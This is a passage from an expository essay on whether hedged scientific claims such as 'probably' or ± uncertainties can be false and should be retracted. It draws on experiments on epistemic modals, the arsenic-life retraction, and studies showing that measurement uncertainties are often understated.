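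MacFarlane objects that people don't treat "might" claims as reports on the speaker's knowledge. Suppose a bystander who saw Joe in Berkeley an hour ago overhears Sally. If Sally says "For all I know, Joe's in Boston", the bystander has no reason to call that false. If she says "Joe might be in Boston", MacFarlane thinks the bystander would call it false, although the two sentences should mean the same if "might" claims report the speaker's knowledge. He also thinks Sally would take back the "might" claim when she heard that Joe had been seen in Berkeley. By contrast, someone who reports a rumour doesn't take the report back when the rumour turns out to be false, because the rumour did exist.

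A contextualist can reply that Sally's claim depends on what everyone in the conversation knows, so it was false if anyone there knew better. But MacFarlane thinks people would react the same way if they were hiding in a closet or listening to a recording a year later. If her claim also depended on what such people know, she could hardly ever be entitled to make it.

The philosopher Huw Price had already found this difficulty with "probably". A surgeon may tell a patient that an operation has probably succeeded and add that a painful test could settle the matter, so the surgeon can't be talking about all the evidence that anyone could obtain. Similarly, a laboratory that expects better balances could not say "probably" if the word covered the evidence from those balances.

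MacFarlane himself defends relativism, the view that the truth of a hedged claim depends on the evidence of whoever is judging it. When the laboratory issues the certificate, its "probably" claim is true as judged by the laboratory. After the second weighing, the same claim is false as judged by anyone who knows about that weighing, including the laboratory. MacFarlane later added a retraction rule, which Marques (2024) quotes in *Falsity and Retraction*: speakers must take back a claim if it is not true as judged from their present situation.

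Having to take a claim back does not mean the laboratory was careless. MacFarlane distinguishes being wrong *in* claiming something from being wrong *to* claim it. If all the evidence points to the butler, Sherlock Holmes is right to name the butler, even if someone else turns out to be the murderer.

In *Norm Conflicts and Epistemic Modals*, Skovgaard-Olsen and Cantwell compare these accounts with Cantwell's objectivism, which holds that a "might" claim is true only if someone who knew all the facts would accept it. Their example is Anthony Fauci, the American infectious-disease expert, who said in March 2020 that the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine might be effective against Covid-19. By July he had concluded from controlled trials that it was not.

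| Question about Fauci's "might" claim | Contextualism | Relativism | Objectivism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was it true as judged in March? | yes | yes | no |
| Is it true as judged in July? | yes | no | no |
| Should Fauci take it back? | no | yes | yes |
| Was he at fault for making it? | no | no | no |

Objectivism gives an odd result if we extend it to "probably". Someone who knew all the facts would know the block's mass, so the "probably" claim would be true only if the mass was in the range. The hedge would not affect whether the claim was true. A laboratory that judged its uncertainties perfectly would make false "probably" claims nearly a third of the time, even though people use the word to allow for such misses.

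All three accounts should yield the same verdict on "our best estimate is 100.0 g". Like "for all I know", the phrase shows whose evidence is meant, so a later weighing doesn't make the claim false. The word "our" and the date on the certificate therefore matter. If a table lists 100.0 g as "the best estimate", without indicating whose it is or when it was made, someone who reads it after the second weighing can fairly reply that it isn't.

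### What people say about "might" claims

The dispute depends partly on what ordinary speakers would say, which philosophers had mostly guessed at. Knobe and Yalcin (2014) tested these guesses in *Epistemic modals and context* with four online experiments, in which participants rated statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree).

Three of the experiments used a story about Fat Tony, a gangster who fakes his own death. On television, one expert says "Fat Tony is dead" and a more cautious one says "Fat Tony might be dead". In the first experiment, 130 people read the story and judged one of these claims. They knew Fat Tony was alive, but they were significantly more inclined to call the cautious claim true than false.

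In the second experiment, Fat Tony watched the programme and called an expert's claim true or false, and 123 participants rated how much they agreed with him. Skovgaard-Olsen and Cantwell report that average agreement for the cautious claim was 4.86 when he called it true and 3.19 when he called it false. For "Fat Tony is dead", it was 2.03 when he called it true and 6.77 when he called it false.

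In the third experiment, both experts later learned the truth and said "I was wrong". The 82 participants thought the confident expert was right to say so, with an average rating of 6.53, but the average for the cautious expert was 4.04, near the middle of the scale.

The last experiment tested falsity and retraction separately. In the scenario, Sally says that Joe might be in Boston, and then George gets an email from Joe, who is in Berkeley. Some of the 159 participants judged whether Sally's claim was false, and others judged whether it would be appropriate for her to take it back. The average rating was about 3 for "false" and about 5.5 for "appropriate to take back". When Sally said that Joe *was* in Boston, both averages were about 6.

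So people think it is right to take back some claims that they don't judge false. This is a problem for relativism, on which Sally should take the claim back because it is now false. It is also a problem for the simplest contextualism, on which she has nothing to take back.

However, Knobe and Yalcin asked whether taking the claim back was appropriate, whereas MacFarlane's rule requires it. Kneer (2022), in *Contextualism Versus Relativism*, tested both "appropriate" and "required". Marques repeated the experiment with 203 people in the United States, and then with 334 Spanish speakers using a translated story.

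| Study | Sally's claim | "False" | "Appropriate to take back" | "Required to take back" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knobe and Yalcin | might be | about 3 | about 5.5 | – |
| Kneer | might be | – | 5.75 | 3.41 |
| Marques, United States | might be | 3.49 | – | 3.26 |
| Marques, Spain | might be | 2.17 | 4.43 | 2.91 |
| Marques, Spain | is | 6.19 | 5.89 | 5.42 |

Marques concludes that people do not recognise the duty to retract that relativism depends on. But in her results, when Sally said flatly that Joe was in Boston, the American participants agreed significantly more that the claim was false than that she had to take it back. Perhaps people think that even a plainly false claim creates no strict duty to retract. If so, their reluctance to require retraction of "might" claims is weaker evidence about "might".

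People also disagreed more than the averages suggest. When Skovgaard-Olsen and Cantwell reanalysed Knobe and Yalcin's data, they found that responses to "might" claims split between agreement and disagreement instead of clustering in the middle. They then ran two experiments, the first with 540 people. Some participants changed their verdict on a claim after new evidence, as relativism predicts. But on average, participants had no strong preference about whether speakers should retract "might" claims. The exception was a group with some training in logic who had committed themselves to objectivism, and they applied the retraction rule.

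Beddor and Egan (2018) report further evidence for relativism and defend a flexible version in which people may judge a claim by their own evidence or by the speaker's. In *The truth about assertion and retraction*, Kneer and Marsili reply that this flexibility makes it hard to see what answers could count against the theory.

These experiments all tested "might" in everyday conversation, and "might" commits a speaker to much less than "probably" or a ± figure does. The participants also weren't going to use the claims in calculations, as a laboratory's customers may. The results therefore can't settle what a laboratory owes its customers, but they do show that judging that a speaker should take a claim back is separate from judging that the claim was false.

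### Why someone would take back a true claim

Knobe and Yalcin suggest that a speaker who retracts a claim is cancelling its effect on the conversation. Once Sally knows that Joe is in Berkeley, she no longer wants anyone to plan for the possibility that he is in Boston. She can retract her claim for this reason without thinking that she said anything false.

Marques gives the example of someone who tells a driver that there is a petrol station around the corner, then realises the driver will expect it to be open. The speaker may want to take the remark back even though there is a station.

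A certificate can mislead in the same way. When the laboratory writes "our best estimate is 100.0 g", it reports what its evidence supports, but customers will also take this as advice to use that number. After the second weighing, the laboratory can stand by its report and still tell customers to use 100.3 g from now on. Likewise, whenever the CODATA committee replaces its recommended values, it withdraws the advice to use the old ones without having to say that they were never the best available.

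A laboratory that certified the mass as between 99.8 and 100.2 g has more to take back. The claim was false, and a customer who relied on it should hear that, even if nobody was careless. Many reports give just a number and a ± figure, so a laboratory may be tempted to treat its certificate as a statement about the block when selling it and as a statement about its evidence when defending it. It could prevent this by stating on the certificate which it means.

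### Whether scientists should claim only what they know

If the flat claim was false, perhaps the laboratory should never have made it. Timothy Williamson argues for the knowledge norm of assertion, which says that people should assert something only if they know it. Others propose weaker norms, which require only that the claim is true, that the speaker has good reason to believe it, or that the speaker believes it.

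On the usual view that knowledge requires truth, the laboratory broke the knowledge norm when it made its flat claim, although it could not have discovered this at the time. Williamson replies that it had a good excuse, which fits the idea of blameless error. Kneer and Marsili illustrate the reply with a driver who promises to collect a friend from the airport but whose car breaks down on the way. The driver has broken the promise but doesn't deserve blame.

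The knowledge norm also gives scientists a reason to hedge, because they can know what their best estimate is, and how they reached it, without knowing the mass.

Early experiments by the philosopher John Turri seemed to support the norm. In one, a watch collector called Maria believes she owns a certain 1990 Rolex because her inventory lists it, but she doesn't own it. A guest asks whether she has one. Most participants thought Maria should not say yes.

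Kneer and Marsili describe several later studies that found the opposite. Kevin Reuter and Peter Brössel pointed out that Maria knew her inventory contained some mistakes, which gave her a reason for doubt. Marsili and Alex Wiegmann asked participants what they had meant by "should", and most had been thinking of what would serve Maria's aims rather than what the rules of conversation allowed. When researchers corrected for such problems, most participants judged that a speaker may make a false claim if the evidence for it is good.

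Defenders of the knowledge norm can say that these participants were excusing Maria. To test this, Marsili and Wiegmann let people answer that she had broken a rule inadvertently. Almost nobody chose that answer, and the great majority said she had broken no rule.

Kneer and Marsili conclude that speakers need good reasons for a claim, and that the aim of making it is truth. They compare a false claim to a missed penalty kick in football, which fails even though the player has broken no rule. Likewise, the laboratory's flat claim about the block failed because the mass was outside the range, but the laboratory was entitled to make it if the work was sound. The surveys are about ordinary speakers, though, and scientists could have good reasons to adopt stricter or looser rules among themselves.

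Dang and Bright (2021) argue for much looser rules in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*. They hold that scientists may properly publish a main result even if it is false, the evidence doesn't justify it, and they don't believe it themselves. Their historical example is the early work of the physicist William H. Bragg, who argued for several years that x-rays were streams of neutral particles. Dang and Bright regard this work as successful science that broke the usual norms of assertion. They argue more generally that science succeeds in the long run because of how scientists work as a community, and that holding each paper to those norms would interfere with this.

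A simplified example shows how that could happen with measurements. Suppose the block's true mass is 100.3 g, the accepted value is 100.1 g, and many laboratories weigh the block with a standard uncertainty of 0.2 g. If they all publish their results, whether or not they believe them, the average will approach 100.3 g and reveal the error in the accepted value. But suppose each laboratory believes its result, and publishes it, only if it is within 0.2 g of the accepted value. Just under half of the results will then appear, and their average will approach 100.16 g, however many laboratories take part.

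This is a good argument for publishing unwelcome results, but a laboratory can publish them without breaking any norm. It can write "our balance gave 100.7 g, and we suspect a fault", which it knows to be true. OPERA did something similar when it announced the apparent speed of its neutrinos and asked others to look for the mistake. Dang and Bright's looser rules seem more useful for theories such as Bragg's, where arguing for an unpopular view as strongly as possible may help science.

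Another objection concerns readers outside science. Dang and Bright apply their rules to claims scientists make to one another, which they distinguish from testimony to the public. A medical ethicist objected in the newsletter Psychiatry at the Margins that the two are hard to separate, because claims in journals quickly reach the general public. Dang and Bright's own article for Nautilus mentions the hundreds of studies that scientists drew on when they debated face mask policy during the pandemic. An official deciding whether water is safe to drink also needs a laboratory value that the evidence justifies.

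If Dang and Bright are right, a critic can't conclude that scientists were wrong to publish a value just because it was false. This argument gives no reason to deny that the value was false, and it doesn't justify inventing data, because other scientists can correct a mistaken conclusion only if they can trust the readings behind it.

### A paper that its authors would not take back

Sometimes a journal withdraws a paper even though the authors stand by it. In December 2010, Felisa Wolfe-Simon and colleagues reported in *Science* that a bacterium from Mono Lake in California could substitute arsenic for phosphorus, an element found in all known life. Other scientists soon criticised the methods, and *Science* published eight technical comments along with the authors' response.

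In 2012, two papers in the same journal described failed attempts to reproduce the findings. According to Scientific American's *‘Arsenic Life’ Microbe Study Retracted after 15 Years of Controversy*, the papers suggested that the bacterium was very good at storing arsenic but did not rely on it to live or reproduce.

*Science* did not retract the paper then. According to Retraction Watch's *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts ‘arsenic life’ paper* (2025), the journal's editors at that time retracted papers only to warn readers of manipulated data or when authors reported a problem. The question of retraction came up again after a *New York Times* reporter contacted the journal in 2024.

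Holden Thorp, the editor in chief, retracted the paper on 24 July 2025. He wrote that there had been no deliberate fraud or misconduct, but that the journal's standards had expanded. It now considers a retraction appropriate if a paper's experiments "do not support its key conclusions". Thorp and the executive editor, Valda Vinson, wrote in a blog post that the journal retracted the paper because they believed contamination explained its results. They said the researchers had not purified the bacterium's nucleic acids well enough before testing them for arsenic.

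Most of the authors signed a letter of objection. They admitted that they could have written and discussed the work more carefully, but stood by their data. They argued that disputes over how well the evidence supports a conclusion are a normal part of science and no reason to retract a paper. One of them, Ariel Anbar of Arizona State University, told Retraction Watch that they had answered the contamination argument in 2011. Anbar also complained that the editors had included that argument in the blog post but not in the retraction notice. NASA, which had helped fund the research, did not support the retraction either, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025).

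Both sides appealed to the guidelines of the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals. It tells editors to consider a retraction if they have clear evidence that the findings are unreliable, whether from misconduct or major error. The authors said that *Science* had alleged neither. Vinson and Thorp replied that the guidelines have long allowed editors to retract papers for honest error.

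The guidelines allow retraction for honest error, so the absence of misconduct doesn't settle the case. The authors have a better complaint, which is that readers should be able to learn from the retraction notice what the error was. Thorp answered that notices don't usually go into such detail, and that the argument about contamination was already well known.

David Sanders, a biologist at Purdue University who had called for the retraction, argued that the paper's evidence had never supported its conclusions, rather than relying on later discoveries. The paper was therefore unsupported when it appeared, as well as probably false, whereas Birge's 1929 value for the Planck constant was false but well supported at the time. Under the standard in Thorp's notice, a journal would have no reason to retract Birge's review.

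Anbar warned that if disputes over interpretation were grounds for retraction, "we'd end up having to retract half the published literature". Journals would run that risk if they retracted every paper that relied on faulty data. Millikan's value for the electron's charge depended on a wrong figure for the viscosity of air, and physicists corrected it without needing anyone to withdraw the work. The CODATA committee stopped using the faulty 2011 rubidium result. For measured values, a better value and an explanation of the old error usually do more good than a retraction.

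Bruce Alberts, who edited *Science* when the arsenic paper appeared, would like journals to retract clearly incorrect papers much more often, so that other scientists don't waste effort on them. He also asked why, in the years since, the authors had not done the obvious experiments to answer their critics. These are good reasons to warn readers. But because *Science* used to associate retraction with manipulated data, many people will take a retraction as an accusation even when the editors deny it. A journal could avoid some of this misunderstanding by stating in the notice whether the claim was false, the evidence was weak or the authors had behaved badly.

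### How people judge speakers whose claims prove false

Criticism of the arsenic paper made Wolfe-Simon the target of intense hostility online, and she withdrew from science. Experiments on how people judge confident speakers suggest that researchers should not hedge everything in response, though they might reasonably conclude from her experience that they should.

Kneer and Marsili describe two such experiments, by Mélinda Pozzi and Diana Mazzarella. A confident claim that turned out to be false did not hurt the speaker's reputation if the evidence for it had been good. Speakers who made confident claims without good evidence lost some credibility even when the claims were true.

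The participants seem to have distinguished a false claim from a careless one, but they were judging speakers in general, not scientists whose published findings had been revised. Being fair to a real researcher during a public controversy is probably harder, especially if critics think the evidence was weak from the start and the researcher still defends it.

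## How often later measurements fall outside earlier uncertainties

A laboratory that reports a ± uncertainty, or writes "probably" on its certificate, can defend a value that was later revised by saying it never claimed the value was exact. This defence works only if the stated uncertainty was about the right size. Several researchers have tested this by comparing published values with one another, and most have found that large discrepancies are much more common than the stated uncertainties imply.

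### Successive distances to the Sun

W. J. Youden, a statistician at the US National Bureau of Standards, collected fifteen values of the average distance from the Earth to the Sun, published between 1895 and 1961. In *Measurement Error*, Cherry reproduces Youden's chart and points out that every best value after the first lies outside the error limits of the value before it.

Fourteen misses in a row are hard to explain by chance. If the limits were only one standard uncertainty wide on each side and all the measurements were equally precise, a new value would miss the previous limits 48% of the time, and the probability of fourteen misses in a row would be well under one in a thousand. Limits of error are usually wider than that, which makes the run even less likely.

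Another of Youden's examples suggests why this happens. Physicists in Ottawa measured the acceleration due to gravity by timing a graduated rule as it fell through an evacuated tube. They got an average of 980.6139 cm/s² from 32 drops of one rule and 980.6124 cm/s² from 32 drops of a second, which they had calibrated just as carefully. The individual drops scattered by 0.0009 and 0.0006, so the averages had standard uncertainties of about 0.00016 and 0.00011 from scatter alone. The averages differ by nearly 8 times the combined uncertainty, and the physicists could not have detected this discrepancy with only one rule.

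Youden observed that physicists changed almost nothing while they were measuring a constant, but that the next laboratory changed everything. The first laboratory's ± figure therefore left out whatever its own equipment got wrong, and nobody could tell afterwards which piece of equipment was responsible. He proposed changing several things at once within one laboratory. The Ottawa team could have divided its 64 drops into four groups of 16:

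| Group | Rule | Clock | Air pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | A | low |
| 2 | first | B | high |
| 3 | second | B | low |
| 4 | second | A | high |

Comparing groups 1 and 2 with groups 3 and 4 is a fair test of the rules because each side includes both clocks and both pressures. Other pairings compare the clocks and the pressures, so the team would have learned about three sources of error from the same number of drops.

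In *Systematic errors in physical constants*, Youden (1961) complained that two laboratories' results almost always differed by many times the error that either had estimated. He concluded that such estimates were irrelevant to the real errors. But Youden picked his examples to make a point, so they don't show how common the problem is.

### The surprise index

*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 2002), a chapter first published as an article in 1986, defines a surprise index as the fraction of new results that fall more than 2.3 of the old standard deviations from the old result. If the old uncertainties were correct and the errors normally distributed, the index would be 2%. For physical constants it was between about 10% and 40%, according to *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999).

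The 2% benchmark assumes that the new result is almost exact. If the new result is only twice as precise as the old one, correct uncertainties would produce surprises about 4% of the time, and if the two are equally precise, 10% of the time. An index of 10% is therefore weak evidence of a problem, while 40% is strong evidence.

People outside physics also underestimate their uncertainty. Hammitt and Shlyakhter report that when psychologists ask people for a range they are 98% sure contains some quantity, the true value typically falls outside it 20 to 45% of the time. Weather forecasters do much better. They make many similar forecasts and soon find out whether they were right, whereas a physicist may wait decades for a better measurement of the same constant.

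### Bailey's comparison of 41,000 measurements

The largest study is by David Bailey, a physicist at the University of Toronto. Bailey (2018), in *Not Normal*, compared about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, each of which had at least five measurements that seemed independent:

- 5,580 results from medical trials, taken from the reviews of the Cochrane collaboration
- 8,469 measurements from the *Review of Particle Physics*
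- 12,380 measurements in nuclear physics, from a table of radioactive isotopes
- 14,097 results from interlaboratory comparisons, in which several laboratories measure the same thing, such as a mass standard or a divided archaeological sample, without knowing one another's answers

He also analysed 320 measurements of seven physical constants. He kept each result as first published, even if its authors later withdrew it, because each was "the best result at the time it was published". This makes the study a fair test of the uncertainties originally reported.

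For every pair of measurements of the same quantity, Bailey calculated

z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

where x₁ and x₂ are the values and u₁ and u₂ their standard uncertainties. This is the same ratio that gave 1.5 and 5 for the two weighings of the metal block. The table gives the percentage of pairs that were further apart than various values of z.

| Measurements | z above 1 | above 2 | above 3 | above 5 | above 10 |
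|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interlaboratory comparisons | 58% | 35% | 23% | 12% | 4.2% |
| Nuclear physics | 38% | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Particle physics | 41% | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Medicine | 47% | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Physical constants | 42% | 22% | 14% | 7.8% | 2.9% |
| Normal distribution | 32% | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% | practically 0 |

Small disagreements are only somewhat more common than expected, but large ones are far more common. A gap of more than 5 combined standard uncertainties should occur in about 6 of every 10 million pairs of measurements, but in medicine it occurred in 1 of every 50.

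These are percentages of pairs, not of measurements. If one result out of ten is badly wrong, it disagrees with the other nine, so 9 of the 45 pairs, or 20%, disagree. The 12% in interlaboratory comparisons could therefore come from about 6% of the results being badly wrong.

Old or careless work doesn't explain the pattern. Nearly all the interlaboratory results were less than 16 years old, and for most of the data, excluding results from before 2000 made no difference. The physical constants did worse than particle physics in general, although physicists care a great deal about them. Much of that difference is due to the gravitational constant.

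### Heavy tails

The particle physics data don't fit the simplest explanation, which is that scientists understate all their uncertainties by the same factor. A factor of 2.2 would account for the 2.4% of pairs that were more than 5 uncertainties apart. But it would also put 65% of pairs more than 1 uncertainty apart, when the real figure is 41%, and fewer than one in 100,000 more than 10 apart, when the real figure is one in 250.

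Bailey found that Student's t-distribution fits much better. It has heavy tails, meaning that very large deviations are much more common than in a normal distribution with a similar middle. A number ν determines how heavy the tails are. For large gaps, the chance of exceeding z falls roughly as 1/z^ν, so with ν = 2, doubling the gap divides the chance by about 4. In nuclear physics, where ν was about 2, the percentage fell from 3.3% for gaps above 5 to 0.9% for gaps above 10. In a normal distribution, it would have fallen by a factor of more than 10¹⁶.

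Heavy tails arise if most ± figures are about right but a few are much too small. Suppose two laboratories each report a standard uncertainty of 0.2 g, and each has a 10% chance of a hidden fault that raises its real uncertainty to 1 g, the same numbers that would have improved the first laboratory's score for the metal block. Then 41% of pairs would differ by more than 1 combined standard uncertainty, 15% by more than 2, 8.1% by more than 3 and 3.3% by more than 5. All four percentages are close to the recorded rates in nuclear and particle physics. Only the 0.15% predicted for gaps above 10 is clearly too low, which suggests that a few real faults are even larger.

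Some of the faults that Bailey describes were simple blunders. In a comparison of radioactivity in water, one laboratory reported 139,352 ± 0.82 becquerels per kilogram when the true figure was about 31. Other faults were much harder to foresee. In 1996 Germany's national laboratory published a value for the gravitational constant that was 50 standard uncertainties from the accepted one, and it took eight years to trace the error to a plausible assumption about an electrical component. At the US national laboratory, a ring that held samples in position slipped slowly over 35 years and spoiled several measurements of how fast radioactive materials decay.

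Bailey also suggests why scientists miss such faults. They look for them by repeating a measurement under different conditions, which usually reveals a large fault. But the checks are hard to make fully independent, because they share people, equipment and theory. In his model, ν is about N − 1 + α, where N is the number of independent checks and α describes how quickly faults become rarer as they get larger. If α is 1, a ν of 2 means the scientists made the equivalent of only two independent checks.

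### The better record of some national laboratories

Bailey found much better agreement among measurements by the six national laboratories that had taken part most often in official comparisons of physical standards, such as those for mass, length and electrical quantities. These were the laboratories of Germany, Japan, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and France. For their measurements of these standards, ν was about 10, which means that gaps above 2 occur 7% of the time, not far from the 4.6% of a normal distribution. Gaps above 5 still occur about once in 2,000 pairs, nearly a thousand times as often as in a normal distribution.

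The same six laboratories had a ν of only about 2 when they did chemical analyses, such as measuring the mercury in salmon or the chromium in steel, so skill can't be the whole explanation for their good record. Bailey credits it to the care they take to be consistent, by sharing methods and regularly comparing results. But laboratories that share a method may also share its errors, and he warns that consistency is easier to achieve than accuracy. In one comparison, the organisers did not publish the results for one quantity because some laboratories had reported "incorrect results". Leaving out such results would make any record look better than it was.

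### The Hubble constant

Some of the least reliable stated uncertainties are those for the Hubble constant, which relates the speeds of galaxies to their distances. In *Hubble tensions*, López-Corredoira (2022) analysed 163 values from 1976 to 2019 and found a weighted mean of 68.3 km/s per megaparsec. Chi-squared was 576, when correct uncertainties would give about 162, so the Birge ratio was 1.9. Nearly 12% of the values were more than three times their stated uncertainty from the mean, compared with 0.27% in a normal distribution. In 1990, Allan Sandage and Gustav Tammann published a value of 52 ± 2, which is eight times its stated uncertainty below the weighted mean.

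López-Corredoira had to remove 27 values, about one in six, before the rest agreed as well as their uncertainties implied. He concludes that at least 15 to 20% of the measurements had understated errors. Agreement improved after 2000, when astronomers began to compare several ways of measuring distance and to state systematic uncertainties separately. He had to remove only six of the 85 values from 2001 to 2019, but he suspects that part of the improvement is only apparent, because many of the later values rely on the same data.

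He applies this record to a current dispute over the Hubble constant. Measurements of nearby stars and exploding stars give 74.0 ± 1.4. Measurements of the radiation left over from the early universe give 67.4 ± 0.5, if the standard model of cosmology is correct. The gap is 4.4 combined standard uncertainties, and many physicists have proposed new theories to explain it. But in the historical record, deviations of 4.4 uncertainties have occurred about 1 time in 28, as often as deviations of 2.1 should. On this calculation, the gap may be another case of understated uncertainties.

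This argument is weaker for the recent values. Seven of the 27 values he removed date from 2012 to 2019 and lie between 73 and 76, on the high side of the dispute. In the analysis of later values, the mean falls between the two sides, so both 74.0 ± 1.4 and 67.4 ± 0.5 count as outliers. If the standard model of cosmology is wrong, both of those uncertainties could be correct, so counting them as understated assumes the model is right. This problem doesn't affect the sixteen outliers from 2000 or earlier, which are enough to show that astronomers often understated their errors in that period.

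### Fifty years of helium measurements

Shortly after the Big Bang, about a quarter of ordinary matter by mass was helium. *Fifty years of primordial helium abundances* (Husain, de Grijs and Bono, 2026) collects 143 values of this fraction published from 1968 to 2022. Most came from the light of glowing gas clouds in other galaxies or from the radiation left over from the early universe.

The statistical analysis found two shifts in the values from gas clouds, around 2006 and 2012, each at about the time astronomers changed how they corrected for known errors. One team published 0.234 ± 0.002 in 1997 and another published 0.2565 ± 0.0010 in 2010, a gap of 10 combined standard uncertainties. A further analysis in 2015 gave 0.2449 ± 0.0040. The 2010 value had a smaller stated uncertainty than the 1997 value, but it was about as far above the 2015 value as the 1997 value was below it.

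The gap of 10 may be too large, because the compilation records statistical uncertainties and some teams stated systematic ones separately. If both teams had allowed a further 0.005 for systematic errors, the gap would be 3.

Many of the values also share data. Only about half of the 143 rest entirely on new observations, and 20 of the values from gas clouds use all or part of one sample from 1998. Suppose each of those 20 had a standard uncertainty of 0.003. The usual formula for a weighted mean would treat them as independent and give 0.003/√20, or about 0.0007. But if a typical sample is itself off by 0.005, analysing it 20 times doesn't reduce that error, and the real uncertainty is

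√(0.005² + 0.0007²) ≈ 0.005

which is about seven times larger. Husain and colleagues recommend a model that keeps these two kinds of error apart.

The recent helium values raise the opposite suspicion, that the results agree too well. Husain and colleagues point to six studies from 2018 to 2022 that used separate data and agreed closely. The values they list run from about 0.2436 to 0.2453, with uncertainties of 0.0026 to 0.007. Chi-squared is about 0.14. If the results were independent and their uncertainties correct, it would average about 5 and be this low less than once in 2,000 times. The uncertainties may have been too large, or the results may not have been independent, perhaps because the teams used the same theory or knew which answer to expect. But close agreement is also expected if the six studies were selected because they agreed. A seventh study, also from 2022 and based on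 new data, gave 0.2370 ± 0.0034. Including it raises chi-squared to 4.6, which is unremarkable for seven results, since correct uncertainties would give about 6.

### Uncertainties that are too large

The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, provides better evidence of overstated uncertainties. When physicists there search for a new particle and don't find it, they publish a limit on how often collisions could be producing it. They also publish the limit they expected to get if the particle doesn't exist, with bands around it that should contain the actual limit 68.3% and 95.4% of the time.

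Sahin and Özcan (2026), in *An Updated Meta-Analysis of LHC Exotic Physics Results*, checked nearly 400 such plots from 55 papers. In papers from the CMS experiment, the narrower band contained the actual limit 66.1% of the time and the wider band 95.3%, almost exactly as often as they should. In papers from the ATLAS experiment, the wider band was too wide, containing the actual limit 99.2% of the time.

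The ATLAS physicists weren't necessarily too cautious. If physicists expect only one background event in a search, the actual limit can hardly be much stronger than expected, and in simulations 92% of limits fell inside the narrower band. The bands can also be too wide if physicists calculate them after fitting their model to the data, and it isn't clear from the papers whether they did. Sahin and Özcan think that small numbers of events and bands wider than the real spread best explain the ATLAS results.

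The study is a narrower test than the others. It compares each result with what the same experimenters expected, so it would miss an error that affects both. Still, it shows that understated uncertainties are not inevitable.

Bailey also found that, in the middle of the distribution, physicists' results scattered 20 to 30% less than their ± figures implied. Physicists may typically make their ± figures slightly too large, although a few are far too small. Alternatively, their results may agree too well because they share methods and expectations.

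### What the comparisons leave open

None of these studies compares measured values with the true values, so they show that many ± figures were too small but usually don't show which ones.

Results can also agree and all be wrong. Henrion and Fischhoff describe six measurements, all from before 1973, of how far certain particle decays break a symmetry between matter and antimatter. The six agreed reasonably well, but later, more accurate measurements differed from their average by about seven standard deviations, and nobody had found the reason. Comparing only the first six would not have revealed any problem with their uncertainties. For this reason, Bailey regards his figures as lower bounds on how common large errors are.

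Dependence between results can also distort the count because many constants are calculated from one another, so a single new measurement can move dozens of them. After a new measurement of Avogadro's constant came out 1.6 standard deviations higher than the 1973 value, *A 1975 least-squares adjustment of values of the fundamental constants* recommended new values for 75 constants. Half of them had moved by 1.0 to 1.5 of the 1973 standard deviations, though only about 18% should have moved by that much if the constants were independent. Counting each of these changes as a separate miss would be misleading.

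In medicine, two results can disagree without either being wrong. The largest disagreement in Bailey's medical data concerned how often two kinds of whooping cough vaccine cause fever. The trials studied different groups of people and defined minor side effects differently, so each result may have been correct for what its trial measured. Such differences are less likely to explain disagreements between laboratories that receive parts of the same sample, and results from those comparisons agreed least well.

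### Why an understated uncertainty is a fault

The main finding holds despite these limits. Across many fields, large misses are thousands of times more common than they would be if errors were normally distributed. This weakens the excuse that an old value came with an uncertainty. When a later value falls far outside the stated range, the stated uncertainty was most likely too small, which is a fault in the report even if the value itself was the best available.

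In Bailey's data, 16% of pairs of particle physics measurements differed by more than two combined standard uncertainties, instead of the 4.6% expected if errors were normally distributed. So if a particle physicist says that a range of two standard uncertainties has a 95% chance of containing the true value, that figure is too high as a success rate. It is also unsupported as a degree of belief, because the physicist could have looked up the record and allowed for it.

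How serious it is to understate an uncertainty depends on the field and the date. Leading national laboratories that weigh metal blocks have records that nearly justify their ± figures, while laboratories that measure traces of mercury do not. Birge's 1929 probable error for the Planck constant was much too small, but it is harder to call unsupported because he had no studies of earlier uncertainties to consult. Physicists have had less of an excuse since Youden's articles appeared.

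Multiplying every uncertainty by the same factor would be too crude. In particle physics, 95% of pairs of measurements were within 3.7 combined standard uncertainties, compared with 1.96 for a normal distribution, so a factor of 1.9 would correct the 95% ranges. But it would make most of the narrower ranges too wide, because most of the original uncertainties were about right. Stating the chance of an overlooked fault separately avoids this problem, and records like Bailey's give a rough idea of that chance. Bender proposed wider uncertainties with a similar aim, for values that reviewers derive from conflicting measurements.

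The central value can also be distorted, since a weighted mean relies on the stated uncertainties. Suppose nine laboratories had reported 31 ± 3 becquerels per kilogram for the water sample, and the tenth had reported 139,352 ± 0.82. The tenth result would get most of the weight because its uncertainty is the smallest, and the mean would be about 83,000. The median, the middle value when the results are in order, would still be 31. Bailey recommends medians and other methods that a few extreme results can't distort.

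An understated uncertainty can also lead people to think they don't need to check. In an example from Hammitt and Shlyakhter, an action pays 1 − θ, where θ is unknown and equally likely to be anywhere between −s and s, and doing nothing pays 0. Someone who believes that s is 1 will think the action can never lose money, and so will pay nothing to measure θ more accurately. If s is really 2, the action loses money one time in four, and finding out θ beforehand would be worth 0.125 on average. The best estimate of θ is zero in both cases, so the person is wrong only about the uncertainty.

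## When a later value is good enough to overrule an earlier one

Counting how often later values fall outside earlier ranges is informative only if the later values are usually better. For the speed of light, physicists once replaced a good value with a worse one. In 1929 Birge recommended 299,796 km/s, with a probable error of 4 km/s, and in 1941 he lowered the value to 299,776 km/s, with the same probable error. The present value is 299,792.458 km/s, so the 1929 figure was 3.5 km/s too high and the 1941 figure 16.5 km/s too low.

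The present value of the speed of light lies within the 1929 range, 299,792 to 299,800 km/s, but outside the 1941 range. Yet a physicist who trusted the new value in 1941 would have concluded that the 1929 value was wrong by five times its probable error. Calling an earlier value wrong therefore requires a better reason to trust the later one than its date.

### The speed of light after 1929

After the measurement that Birge adopted in 1929, Michelson began a more ambitious one near Laguna Beach, California. He died early in the work, but his colleagues Pease and Pearson took almost 3,000 readings and published the result in 1935. Isaac's *Escape from Zanzibar* (2022) describes how other measurements agreed with it at first but later disagreed. The table adds Birge's 1929 value and a 1972 measurement that Beauchemin and Staley cite. The stated errors are of different kinds, and Birge's are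 probable errors.
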